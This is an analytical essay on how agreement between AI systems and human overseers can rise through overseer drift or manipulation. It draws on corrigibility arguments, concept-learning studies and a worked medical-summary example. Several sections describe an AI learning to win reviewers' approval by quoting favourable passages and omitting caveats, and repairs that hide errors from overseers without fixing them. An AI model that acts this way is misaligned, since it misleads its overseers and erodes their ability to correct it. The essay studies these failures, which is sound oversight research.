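# Overseer Concept Drift and Manipulated Agreement in Human–AI Correction Loops

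## What agreement between an overseer and an AI is taken to show

AI developers rely heavily on human *overseers* to correct their systems. In a *correction loop*, one or more overseers judge a system's outputs, developers change the system in response, and the cycle repeats. People usually take agreement as a sign that the loop is working. If the system and its overseers give the same verdict on more cases this month than last, people tend to conclude that the system has learned what the overseers mean.

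Treating agreement as evidence that an AI has learned what its overseers mean assumes that the overseers still apply the concept they started with, and that the judgments they record are the ones they would reach after careful examination. But agreement increases when either side's judgments move toward the other's. It also increases when the AI learns which outputs people approve, which may be quite different from learning what they mean.

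In an invented example, a medical charity employs reviewers to check short summaries of research papers. It wants a system that can recognise a "well-supported" summary, meaning one whose claims the underlying study bears out. For each summary, the system gives a verdict (well-supported or not) and a few sentences of justification with quotations from the study. The reviewers read all this before recording their own verdict. Developers then adjust the system towards output that the reviewers endorse, and the process repeats the next week with a new batch.

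### Concepts and feedback

A *concept* here is whatever a person or system uses to sort cases. It need not be a definition, and most reviewers probably could not write down the rule they use to judge whether a summary is well-supported. An *ontology* is the whole set of concepts a person or system uses to divide up the world. The reviewers' ontology includes sample size and control groups. The system's might include those too, or it might have a single concept that combines them with the number of figures per paragraph.

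A shared word is weak evidence of a shared concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its pictures. Its labels were presumably correct as long as the wolves appeared in snow. The paper also gives the hypothetical case of an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who discuss "motion" and make no progress, because one theory explains changes of quality and the other explains projectiles. The worry goes back to W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The speaker's behaviour doesn't settle whether the word means a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit. A reviewer who has watched the system get 70 summaries right is in much the same position, since many different concepts would have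 produced the same 70 verdicts.

*Learning from human feedback* is a family of methods that developers use to change a system based on people's judgments. In the simplest version, developers treat reviewers' verdicts as labels and adjust the system's internal parameters until its outputs match. In the version familiar from chatbots, reviewers pick the better of two outputs, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those picks, and they then adjust the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Both versions train on recorded judgments. The reviewer's concept affects training only through those judgments, which also reflect the reviewer's haste and liking for tidy prose. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) describes a design that makes this explicit, an "approval-directed" agent for which human preferences simply are people's answers to questions about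 how happy they would be if the agent took some action.

### How much of an ontology a system might already share

Correction would be much easier if AI systems started with roughly the right concepts. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the claim that they will, because many kinds of mind learning from the same world come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits it into three parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary much shorter than the full description contains all the information that is relevant far away. For example, a gear has a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is all one needs to know about it to predict the gearbox. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought. The third is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn approximately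 the same summaries. The reason to expect this convergence is that noise and chaos destroy most low-level detail before it can affect anything at a distance, so any mind trying to predict its surroundings has the same few durable facts to work with.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is more reassuring in its strong version, which says that people and AI systems converge on one natural set of concepts. John Maxwell, in the discussion of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, called this the "unique abstraction hypothesis" and thought it pretty much false, because cultures and academic fields divide up the same world differently even though human brains are nearly identical in design. He accepted a weak version, the "useful abstraction hypothesis", which says that many sets of concepts are useful and the human ones are among a manageable number of candidates. If only the weak version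 holds, someone still has to check which candidate a given system is using.

Wentworth's wording, "approximately the same", falls between these positions. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) divide the hypothesis into increasingly strong claims. It holds first that most cognitive systems draw on subsets of a common stock of concepts, then that this stock is roughly discrete, so its concepts do not blend into one another. Finally, it holds that general-purpose systems can learn any of these concepts, and that both humans and machine-learning models do in fact draw on them. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow that slightly different variants of a concept may suit different systems, depending on their values and environment, but under the hypothesis this variation is small.

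The most important step in the argument for correction is that natural concepts are discrete. Wentworth argued in the same discussion that if no natural concept lies arbitrarily close to another, then pointing near enough to one identifies it unambiguously. This would explain how people learn a word from a few examples, and a few corrections might likewise be enough for the system to learn a concept.

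"Well-supported" is probably not that kind of concept. Another participant in the exchange observed that a human concept can be recovered from the world only if it depends mostly on the thing it refers to, which is more plausible for trees than for justice. "Well-supported" looks closer to justice. How large a sample has to be, or how much hedging a claim needs, depends partly on a field's conventions, which differ between nutrition research and particle physics.

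The general evidence is also mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But separate training runs of BERT, an early language model, generalised differently on later tasks. In another experiment, networks with the same architecture learned different representations even when given the same data in the same order. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, says "We don't know" whether the hypothesis is true, and adds that the hypothesis does not yet have a good technical definition.

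Some people hope that a rough match between an AI's concepts and its overseers' is enough, provided that correction continues. Christiano argues that a system with only an approximate idea of what its overseers want can already predict that they would like the approximation to improve and would object to being misled. He describes a broad "basin of attraction" in which errors shrink over time, but *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this picture. If this hope is sound, the concepts need not match at the start, but overseers do need to be able to tell that the concepts are converging, and they mostly judge this by agreement.

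### From 70 to 95

*Agreement* is the share of cases on which the system and its overseer now give the same verdict. *Fidelity* is the share on which the system's verdict matches the *reference standard*, the judgments against which its use of the concept ought to be measured. Psychologists who record behaviour by direct observation have long distinguished the two. *Accuracy of paper-and-pencil systematic observation versus computer-aided systems* took a calculation that normally measures reliability by comparing two observers and used it to measure accuracy by comparing observations with a predetermined criterion record. Kazdin (1977), in *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment*, warned that agreement between observers, however one computes it, can be trusted only if someone has removed the biases that can distort it. The charity in the example has no criterion record, so it can compare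 the system's verdicts only with those of its reviewers.

Suppose reviewers judge a set-aside sample of 100 summaries with the full studies open, before they have seen anything from the system. Their verdicts serve as the reference standard. The system then judges the same summaries and matches the reviewers on 70, so agreement and fidelity to the standard are both 70% at first. Some months later, the system and the reviewers agree on 95 of these summaries. There are at least three ways this could have happened.

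The system may have moved to the reviewers' standard by correcting 25 of its 30 mistakes while that standard stayed the same. In that case, fidelity is 95.

The reviewers may instead have moved to the system's standard. In that case, the system's verdicts are the same as at the start and fidelity is still 70, but the reviewers have adopted its opinion on 25 of the 30 disputed summaries.

Alternatively, the system has learned what the reviewers approve. They rarely object to "well-supported" when the justification quotes the study's favourable passages and omits its caveats. The system has therefore fixed none of its 30 mistakes and has changed 10 correct rejections to "well-supported", leaving 40 wrong verdicts. The reviewers, pressed for time, approve 35 of these and catch 5. Agreement is 95, but fidelity has fallen to 60. The same reviewers would still give all their original verdicts if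 they read the full studies without the justifications.

| What happened | Agreement | Fidelity | Reviewers' recorded verdicts that match their first ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system moved to the reviewers' standard | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| The reviewers moved to the system's standard | 95 | 70 | 75 |
| The system learned what reviewers approve | 95 | 60 | 65 |

The last column matters because agreement alone does not determine fidelity to the reference standard, which is the reviewers' first verdict. With only two possible verdicts, the system misses that standard when either it disagrees with the reviewers or the reviewers have departed from their first verdict, but not both. Let A be agreement, F fidelity and R the reviewers' match with their own first verdicts, all out of 100. Then F is at least A + R − 100 and at most 100 − |A − R|. If A is 95 and R is 100, F is 95. If A is 95 and R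 is 75, F is between 70 and 80. If A is 95 and nobody has measured R, F could be anything from 0 to 100.

All of this takes the first verdicts as the standard, which is disputable. If the reviewers who came to agree with the system did so because it kept pointing out flaws they had missed, their later verdicts are arguably the better standard, and the unchanged system scores 95 against those.

### What kind of change, and what produced it

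Reviewers' judgments can shift in two ways. *Recalibration* changes how strictly they apply a concept without changing its meaning, as when reviewers who used to require 60 patients in a study now accept 40. *Redefinition* changes what the concept includes or which features count towards it, as when reviewers begin to treat a long list of citations as support, or stop asking about control groups. In the simplest case, recalibration moves the cut-off but keeps the ranking of summaries from worst to best supported, while redefinition changes the ranking. If the 25 changed verdicts all went from "not supported" to "supported" and all concerned borderline summaries, a looser cut-off would account for them. Changes in both directions would need some other explanation.

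Health researchers use the name "response shift" for the same problem in patients who rate their own condition before and after treatment, since they may not use the same scale both times. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of someone who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3 because they have learned what a 10 is like. This change of scale is called recalibration. Someone who has been through depression and now counts exhaustion as part of mental health has instead redefined the term. In an early case from education research in 1979, people reported more dogmatism in themselves after a programme that was supposed to reduce it, yet told interviewers that the programme had helped. The researchers concluded that the participants' internal standard for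 dogmatism had changed.

The usual scheme in this field also counts recalibration as a change of meaning, and adds a third category, reprioritisation, for changes in how much each component matters. For a correction loop, it is more useful to separate strictness from meaning, as a 1976 typology of organisational change did, and to treat changes in which features count as redefinition. Real cases will not always fit a single category. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, found that redefinition of a concept commonly occurred with reprioritisation.

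*Overseer concept drift* is any change, for better or worse, in how an overseer applies or defines a concept that is caused by interaction with the system. It can happen without anyone intending it. Even when no AI is involved, people who code behaviour from a fixed scheme can drift from it, which sports researchers call "observer drift". *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* cites an earlier study in which coders' consistency had shifted at retests after one week and after four. Its own coding varied minimally over nine months, so such drift is a risk but not a certainty. Conversation is a more direct mechanism. Rane and colleagues review evidence that people align their concepts by adapting to one another as they talk, and they want AI systems to take part in the same mutual adjustment. If AI systems do, we should expect the overseer's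 concepts to shift somewhat too.

*Manipulated agreement* is approval that a system has learned to obtain by affecting the overseer, or what the overseer sees, instead of by meeting the standard. Its training history sets it apart. In the example, justifications without caveats won more approval, so training strengthened whatever produced them; the system need not have intended anything. Drift and manipulation can coincide, as when training rewards outputs that gradually loosen the reviewers' own standard.

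There are four views of what a rise in agreement from 70 to 95 probably means, and a person could hold different ones about different systems. The first is that repeated correction works, and can bring a system to its overseers' standard even if its concepts matched theirs only roughly at the start. The second is that overseers who change their verdicts are often learning, so their earlier judgments are the wrong standard to measure against. The third, held by sceptics of the first two, is that agreement can rise through drift alone, without the system getting closer to the standard or the overseers learning anything. The fourth is that training that rewards approval gives a system an incentive to manipulate the people who grant it.

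## The view that repeated correction can replace shared concepts

People who think that correction works claim that an AI doesn't have to start out with its overseers' concepts. A system with a rough grasp of "well-supported" will misjudge some summaries. But if each round of correction removes more errors than it adds, and the system does not resist the changes, it should end up close to the reviewers' standard even from a fairly poor start. In most engineering, people likewise build a bad version of something, watch it fail and fix it.

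### The basin of attraction

Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument for this view in *Corrigibility*. He calls an AI *corrigible* if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and stay in control of it. He proposes to get this behavior from an "act-based" agent, which acts on its overseers' short-term preferences, rather than from a special rule. Those preferences include being able to correct the agent. When the overseers press the off switch, it turns off because that is what they want at that moment. If an agent resists correction, it has mispredicted its overseers' preferences.

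Christiano argues that a system can be wrong about "well-supported" and still predict that people don't want to be misled, because a crude model of a person is enough to predict such a basic wish. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such predictions look easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replied that it is much harder to devise a deception than to tell, from a description of a plan, whether the plan misleads someone. A system clever enough to deceive its overseers strategically should therefore be able to recognise that they would object. On this account, the system still needs a few shared concepts from the start, such as what it is to mislead someone, and correction supplies the rest.

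Christiano argues that an agent with slightly wrong goals of its own will tend to build successors with the same wrong goals, or worse ones. A corrigible agent instead tries to build successors that share its overseers' preferences, even though it understands those preferences imperfectly. He calls this a basin because many starting points lead to the same place, so the system only has to start "close enough". He compares its progress to "walking along the bottom of a ravine", where a small stumble does no harm, rather than along a balance beam. If he is right, overseers need not worry about every slight error and can watch for the rare one large enough to take the system out of the basin.

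Whether repeated correction works depends largely on why the system accepts it. Christiano contrasts his agent with one that accepts correction only because doing so serves long-term values it shares with its overseers. If its values differ even slightly from theirs, the two become adversaries. He also admits that his argument is "not at all formal", and that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly throw it off course.

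Max Harms has proposed a related design, "Corrigibility as a Singular Target", which makes corrigibility the AI's only goal. He thinks other goals, such as making the world good, give an AI reasons to resist shutdown, so developers should leave them out. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that essentially no empirical work has followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea.

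### Whether human values have a basin too

Even if Christiano is right, correction only brings the AI to what its overseers prefer, and those preferences may be wrong. Suppose the charity's reviewers have always been too lenient with nutrition research. A perfectly corrigible system will learn their leniency. For mistakes like this to shrink as well, there would have to be a second basin around the values people would hold if they corrected their own errors.

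Critics have used this point to pose a dilemma for Christiano's argument. If human values have no such basin, a corrigible AI could faithfully serve bad preferences. If they do have one, corrigibility loses much of its special appeal, because other methods can rely on the basin too. One such method is *value learning*, in which an AI builds a model of what people value and acts on it. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* accepts the second possibility and argues that value learning, by construction, converges on human values if it starts close enough to them. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* extends the claim to quite crude approximations, provided they contain a certain minimum.

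One more cautious reply is that the basin is probably wide in some directions and narrow in others. Reviewers who listen to objections can recover from a wrong opinion about nutrition studies, but reviewers who punish anyone who objects may not recover from any error. Another is that corrigibility at least leaves the question open, whereas a value learner might make its best guess permanent. But overseers who refuse to reconsider could make their errors just as permanent through a corrigible AI, and a value learner's model might at least be open to inspection. So far these arguments rest mostly on intuition, and nobody knows how wide the basin is.

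### What correction has repaired

There is better evidence for the narrower claim that people can repair wrong concepts in existing systems, though the repairs tend to be partial.

In *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), 26 non-experts corrected image classifiers. One classifier was supposed to tell waterbirds from landbirds but relied on whether there was water in the background. Participants saw pictures from one class that the classifier had got right and wrong, and filled in the blank in "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." The software showed them how well their phrase separated the mistakes from the successes, and they could try again. A program then split the training pictures of that class into those that matched the phrase and those that didn't, and retrained the classifier's last layer to reduce its error on whichever group it handled worse. Participants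 spent an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset.

The researchers measured accuracy on the group that each classifier handled worst, such as waterbirds on land. For the birds, this was 63.4% after ordinary retraining and 69.8% with the participants' phrases. The corresponding figures for celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour were 31.1% and 83.7%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The researchers counted only each participant's best phrase, and they chose it by the same accuracy score they reported. Balancing the classes in the training data, without any human feedback, raised the celebrity figure to 65.8%. Overall accuracy on the birds was also much lower with the phrases, at 84.1% compared with 96.0% after ordinary retraining.

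Lee and colleagues then used the tool themselves on ImageNet, a large and much-studied photograph collection. They found 31 subpopulations on which a standard classifier kept failing, and they believe nobody had identified these before. The classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings, for instance, but missed every sliding door on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on the 31 groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. Human input did help, since retraining on keywords from a fully automatic method slightly reduced accuracy on that method's own hard cases. But the process was better at finding the wrong concepts than at fixing them. The corrected classifier still failed on about seven in ten pictures from the 31 groups, and this round of correction removed only about a tenth of the errors there.

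A single correction can sometimes fix more than the feature it addresses. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers that first predict a list of features, such as white wings or an orange beak, and then name the bird from that list. Ordinarily, correcting one feature leaves the others unchanged, and it takes about 13 corrections per image to raise accuracy from 68% to 90%. Singhi and colleagues added a component that revises related features after each correction, since a bird with white wings is more likely to have a white belly. In some settings this cut the number of corrections needed by over 70%. However, people had chosen the list of features in advance, so the classifiers started with their overseers' concepts, which correction is supposed to make unnecessary.

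It is less obvious that people can still add anything today's chatbots couldn't work out alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, such as by swapping cause and effect or deleting a key detail, then had models revise the answers with and without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the planted errors when told only to improve the answer, and 95.6% when the feedback explained the fix. In a smaller test, just telling it that something was wrong raised the figure to 89.7%. For problems that users had complained about in real conversations, feedback raised the share Gemini fixed from 70% to 89%, and the share a much smaller model fixed from 26% to 53%.

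Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked a stronger model to choose the better of two revisions when only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. When Gemini wrote the revisions, this judge picked the fixed one in 54.6% of the planted cases and 34% of the real ones. It seemed to favour changes of style over substance. If this holds generally, developers who replace human overseers with a model will lose the human signal mostly on errors that models can't fix by themselves.

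These numbers warrant caution. One model wrote the feedback on the planted errors, and another judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. Human annotators agreed well with its judgments for planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly for real conversations (0.24). The experiment also involved no retraining, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the result to carry over.

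Good feedback does not guarantee repair, even over several rounds. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a model attempted a problem, a second model with near-complete access to the correct answers gave it targeted feedback, and the first model tried again. The models' accuracy levelled off below what such feedback should have made possible. For the strongest model tested, Claude 3.7 Thinking, most remaining errors came from resistance to the feedback rather than flaws in it. That model is now several generations old, but the much newer Gemini 3 Flash still left more than 4% of planted errors in place after being told how to fix them.

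### Errors that nobody sees

All these studies concern errors that somebody had already identified. The following example uses invented numbers and also includes errors that nobody notices. A system judges 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong by the reference standard. Overseers can recognise 150 of these errors, but the other 50 look right to them. Each round of correction fixes 40% of the remaining recognisable errors and introduces no new ones.

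| Rounds completed | Recognisable errors left | Visible disagreement | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 90 | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 54 | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 32 | 3.2% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 19 | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 12 | 1.2% | 6.2% |

Correction has cut the system's errors to less than a third of what they were, but the overseers now see only about a fifth of the remaining errors, down from three quarters at the start. More rounds won't help much, because they repair only visible errors. If V errors are visible at the start, H are hidden and each round repairs a share r of the visible ones, then V(1 − r)ⁿ + H errors remain after n rounds. After ten rounds, visible disagreement is about 0.1%, but true error is still 5.1%.

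The constant repair rate is optimistic, given the resistance that *Feedback Friction* found. Errors that resist repair at least stay visible. A repair that hides an error without removing it is worse, and *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* warns that this can easily happen in machine learning. The easiest way to get rid of a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, but afterwards nobody knows whether the training changed the underlying cause or only taught the system to pass the test. If a tenth of the repairs in the illustration only hid the error, visible disagreement would still be 1.2%, but true error would be about 7.5%.

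The essay argues more broadly that testing stops helping once developers have fixed the problems it can reveal. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The shipbuilders will soon fix the leaks, but most of the difficulty is in working out how the ocean differs from the lake, and more tests on the lake don't reveal that. Similarly, developers test an AI while it has little control over anything and has not yet thought much about its own goals, and both may change later. A corrigible AI could help look for hidden flaws, but like its developers, it would be speculating about future conditions.

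Defenders of gradual improvement argue that catching any problem helps, and that better tools for examining a model's internals will reveal some hidden errors. In the illustration, this would move cases out of the group of 50. The essay accepts this but expects the gains to run out quickly. One reader asked why an AI could not notice problems as conditions change and report them while it is still willing to. The author replied that this could happen with gradual changes, but thought most of the relevant ones would be sudden. I think the reader's objection is fair, because the answer depends largely on how fast such changes happen, and nobody has yet observed them.

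### What the argument needs

Repeated correction can bring a system to its overseers' standard only if that standard stays the same throughout the process and the overseers can see the errors that matter. The training also must not reward the system for how the overseers judge it, or the system may learn to influence their judgment.

Christiano says that corrigibility protects against gradual drift, but he means drift in the AI's values as developers build more powerful systems out of weaker ones. He doesn't claim that the standard stays fixed, and he wants AI to help people clarify their preferences, which would presumably change some of their judgments. In the *Clarify* experiments, the standard stayed fixed because the labels on the pictures did. The charity's reviewers have no such labels, so if their standard changes, a system that follows their corrections will follow the change.

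He says more about whether overseers can see the important errors. He expects that when systems fail to predict the overseer's wishes, the failures will show up early, in weak systems, and become less likely as systems get smarter. For situations unlike those in training, he relies on adversarial training, in which developers deliberately search for inputs that make the system fail. But he concedes that a learned disposition to accept correction can also fail in such situations, and so is not adequate protection against them. *Clarify* offers only limited evidence that overseers can see the important errors, because the labels had already sorted the pictures into successes and mistakes, and participants only had to explain the errors, not find them. Even then, some noticed only what was visually obvious, and the method can't help with errors that are hard to describe briefly. An overstated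 claim in a medical summary is probably harder to spot than water in the background of a duck picture.

Christiano relies on the design of the approval-directed agent to prevent manipulation. If the agent is considering an action because it would manipulate its overseers, it should predict that they would object. This helps only if the agent predicts the approval of someone who understands what the action would do. Harms makes avoiding manipulation part of the AI's goal. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* identifies a tension in his design, because an AI that helps to build its own successor would have a strong incentive to let the human make certain mistakes. *Clarify* avoids the problem because its classifiers gain nothing from a participant's approval. Chatbots trained on people's ratings lack that protection.

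## The view that overseers who change their concepts are learning

People who take the second view doubt that the overseers' standard should stay fixed while the AI moves towards it. Overseers who work with a capable system encounter kinds of cases they had never considered, and some overseers change their minds for good reasons.

### Concepts that are new but natural

Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis say a concept can be natural without being familiar, because the concepts a mind forms depend on what it has observed. In their example, someone who has never seen snow probably has no concept of it, but will recognize it as a kind of thing as soon as they see it. On this account, people who lack a concept may only lack the observations needed to form it.

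They expect much the same with AI. A system may use concepts that no person has yet, but people should still be able to use them, at least until AI systems can handle concepts too large to fit in a human brain. Learning them could take effort, just as someone from two hundred years ago would have found quantum mechanics very hard, though perhaps not impossible, to learn.

Suppose the charity's reviewers have never distinguished between studies that count strokes and studies that only measure blood pressure. The system keeps rejecting summaries that claim a drug "prevents strokes" when the study only measured blood pressure. After a few rejections, the reviewers see the difference and start rejecting such summaries themselves. Agreement rises entirely because the reviewers changed their standard, and few people would want them to return to the old one.

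Recognition is fairly weak evidence that a concept is good, though, because many people also recognise their friends in descriptions of star signs. And the newcomers saw the snow for themselves, whereas the reviewers learn about medical research partly from justifications that the system wrote.

### What the natural latents theorem guarantees

The snow argument would be stronger if we could say exactly which concepts carry over from one mind to another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Natural Latents*. A *latent variable* is something unobserved that a model uses to explain its observations, such as the bias of a die, which we can only infer from the rolls.

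They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each built a probabilistic model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂. These might be two well-separated regions of gas in a container. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the gas, but their models may use completely different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Λ accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. Once Alice knows Λ, learning about one gives her no further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
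- **Redundancy.** Alice can work out Λ from either observable alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature nearly meets both conditions. Alice can estimate it from either region of the gas, and once she knows it, she can learn almost nothing about one region from the detailed state of the other.

If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable of Bob's that also satisfies mediation. This is because anything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable. Alice can compute hers from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must contain it.

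The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, she has to be able to compute her latent variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is redundancy. So among latent variables that satisfy mediation, only the natural ones come with this guarantee. If Alice's and Bob's are both natural, each determines the other.

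Real concepts will rarely meet the conditions exactly, so it matters that the result still holds approximately when they come close. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails was more common in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that the coin's bias also determines which side was more common, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

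If the system's concept is a natural latent, reviewers who can fully explain the same observations already have the information needed to express it, so they could understand it in their own terms. But for the same reason, the theorem is no reason for them to drop their old concept.

It also leaves many questions about real overseers unanswered. Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about the two observables and agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. A real system and its reviewers may make different predictions, since the system may have read every trial of a drug when the reviewers have read one. Natural latents do not always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell note that where they do, people would still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

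This leaves open what counts as "well-supported". A drug's average effect is plausibly close to a natural latent over two halves of a large trial, since each half gives nearly the same estimate. But to call a claim about the drug well-supported, the reviewers also need a cut-off for how large and how certain the effect has to be. Anyone who understands the effect can understand a cut-off, but there are endlessly many possible ones. The theorem doesn't establish that it would be an improvement for the reviewers to come to accept the system's cut-off.

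### Criteria that people find by grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that people cannot fully state their standard before they see what a system produces. Nine practitioners who had built products with language models had up to 40 minutes to work out how to evaluate one. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. The participants marked outputs as good or bad and chose criteria, which a tool turned into automatic checks.

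The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of their criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had.

Some of these changes look like ordinary clarification. One participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to decide whether the rule against hashtags excluded the company or only the symbol, because the original rule didn't cover the case. Another participant said twice that they had marked an output as bad only to be consistent with their earlier grades. Keeping the standard fixed made the record worse, because the grade no longer matched what the participant thought.

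Other changes are harder to defend. Two participants evaluating a named-entity recognition task began with the rule that every entity the model extracted must be a proper noun. After seeing that many outputs mixed proper nouns with other words, they wanted to recalibrate the rule to require only that most entities be proper nouns. They may have realised that the strict rule was pedantic. But named entities usually are proper nouns, so they may instead have lowered their standard to match what the model could do.

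A machine-learning model *overfits* when it adapts to quirks of the examples it has seen and then does badly on new ones. People can overfit their criteria in a similar way. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria settle down after enough grading, because participants adapted theirs to the behaviour of the particular model. If they are right, a new model would lead to another round of changes. The study was too short to test this, and it had no outside measure of whether the later criteria were better.

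*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found the same drift, but with qualifications. The participants were ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers) and ten lay people who had used such services. Each wrote criteria for three prompts before seeing any answers, then read three model-written answers to each prompt and revised the criteria. Five language models did the same.

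The experts knew much of what they wanted before reading any answers. Dietitians, for example, had already set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre and protein. After reading the answers, experts tended to add criteria in response to errors and lay people in response to gaps, while the language models did neither. An expert who adds a criterion because an answer contradicts established nutrition science is probably refining the standard, since the science does not depend on the answer.

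However, Szymanski and colleagues also found that all three groups converged once they had read the outputs, because they all wrote criteria about features explicitly present in them. They warn that relying on language models alone could overfit the criteria to flawed responses. They don't extend this warning to the human participants, but the convergence is reason for a little caution there too. Groups that read the same outputs could agree more afterwards because the outputs drew their attention to the same features, whether or not those features mattered.

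### Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

The best example of people learning an AI's concepts comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

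They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction, using as few components as possible, along which the preferred positions scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step.

Most of the directions they found were useless for teaching, so they filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of those left because AlphaZero's games captured them no better than human games did. The grandmasters therefore saw a highly selected group of concepts, and the study provides little evidence about how teachable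 a typical AI concept is.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues give percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
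|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The study describes no comparison group that solved both sets without the teaching. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so some of the gain may have come from an easier second set.

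The players' comments support the case for learning more convincingly than their scores do. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move left a lasting weakness near the opponent's king, which in one line justified a queen sacrifice. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster could explain why the provocation worked. On new puzzles for that concept, the same player's score rose from zero to two out of four.

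The teaching did not always work. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up material for space, then missed its move in a later puzzle on the same concept because the opponent seemed able to hold on to the extra material. Several players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

### Success that does not depend on the teacher

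The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters were scored on agreement with the AI they were learning from, just as a charity might score its reviewers on agreement with the system. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a player could do better on the next set by guessing its moves, without believing they were the best ones.

This matters less in chess because we have independent reasons to trust the teacher. The rules determine who has won, and AlphaZero could not have become so strong if its moves had only looked good. A grandmaster who doubts a move can also play out the consequences. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ground truth is much easier to establish there than in science or medicine, but they did not test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

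Even in chess, concepts that work for an AI teacher may not suit a human pupil. AlphaZero chooses moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, and it isn't rewarded for finishing quickly. Human players get tired, have limited time and face opponents who make mistakes, so in a drawn position it can be sensible for them to complicate the game in the hope of an error. A grandmaster who fully adopted AlphaZero's standard for a good move could lose some useful human tricks.

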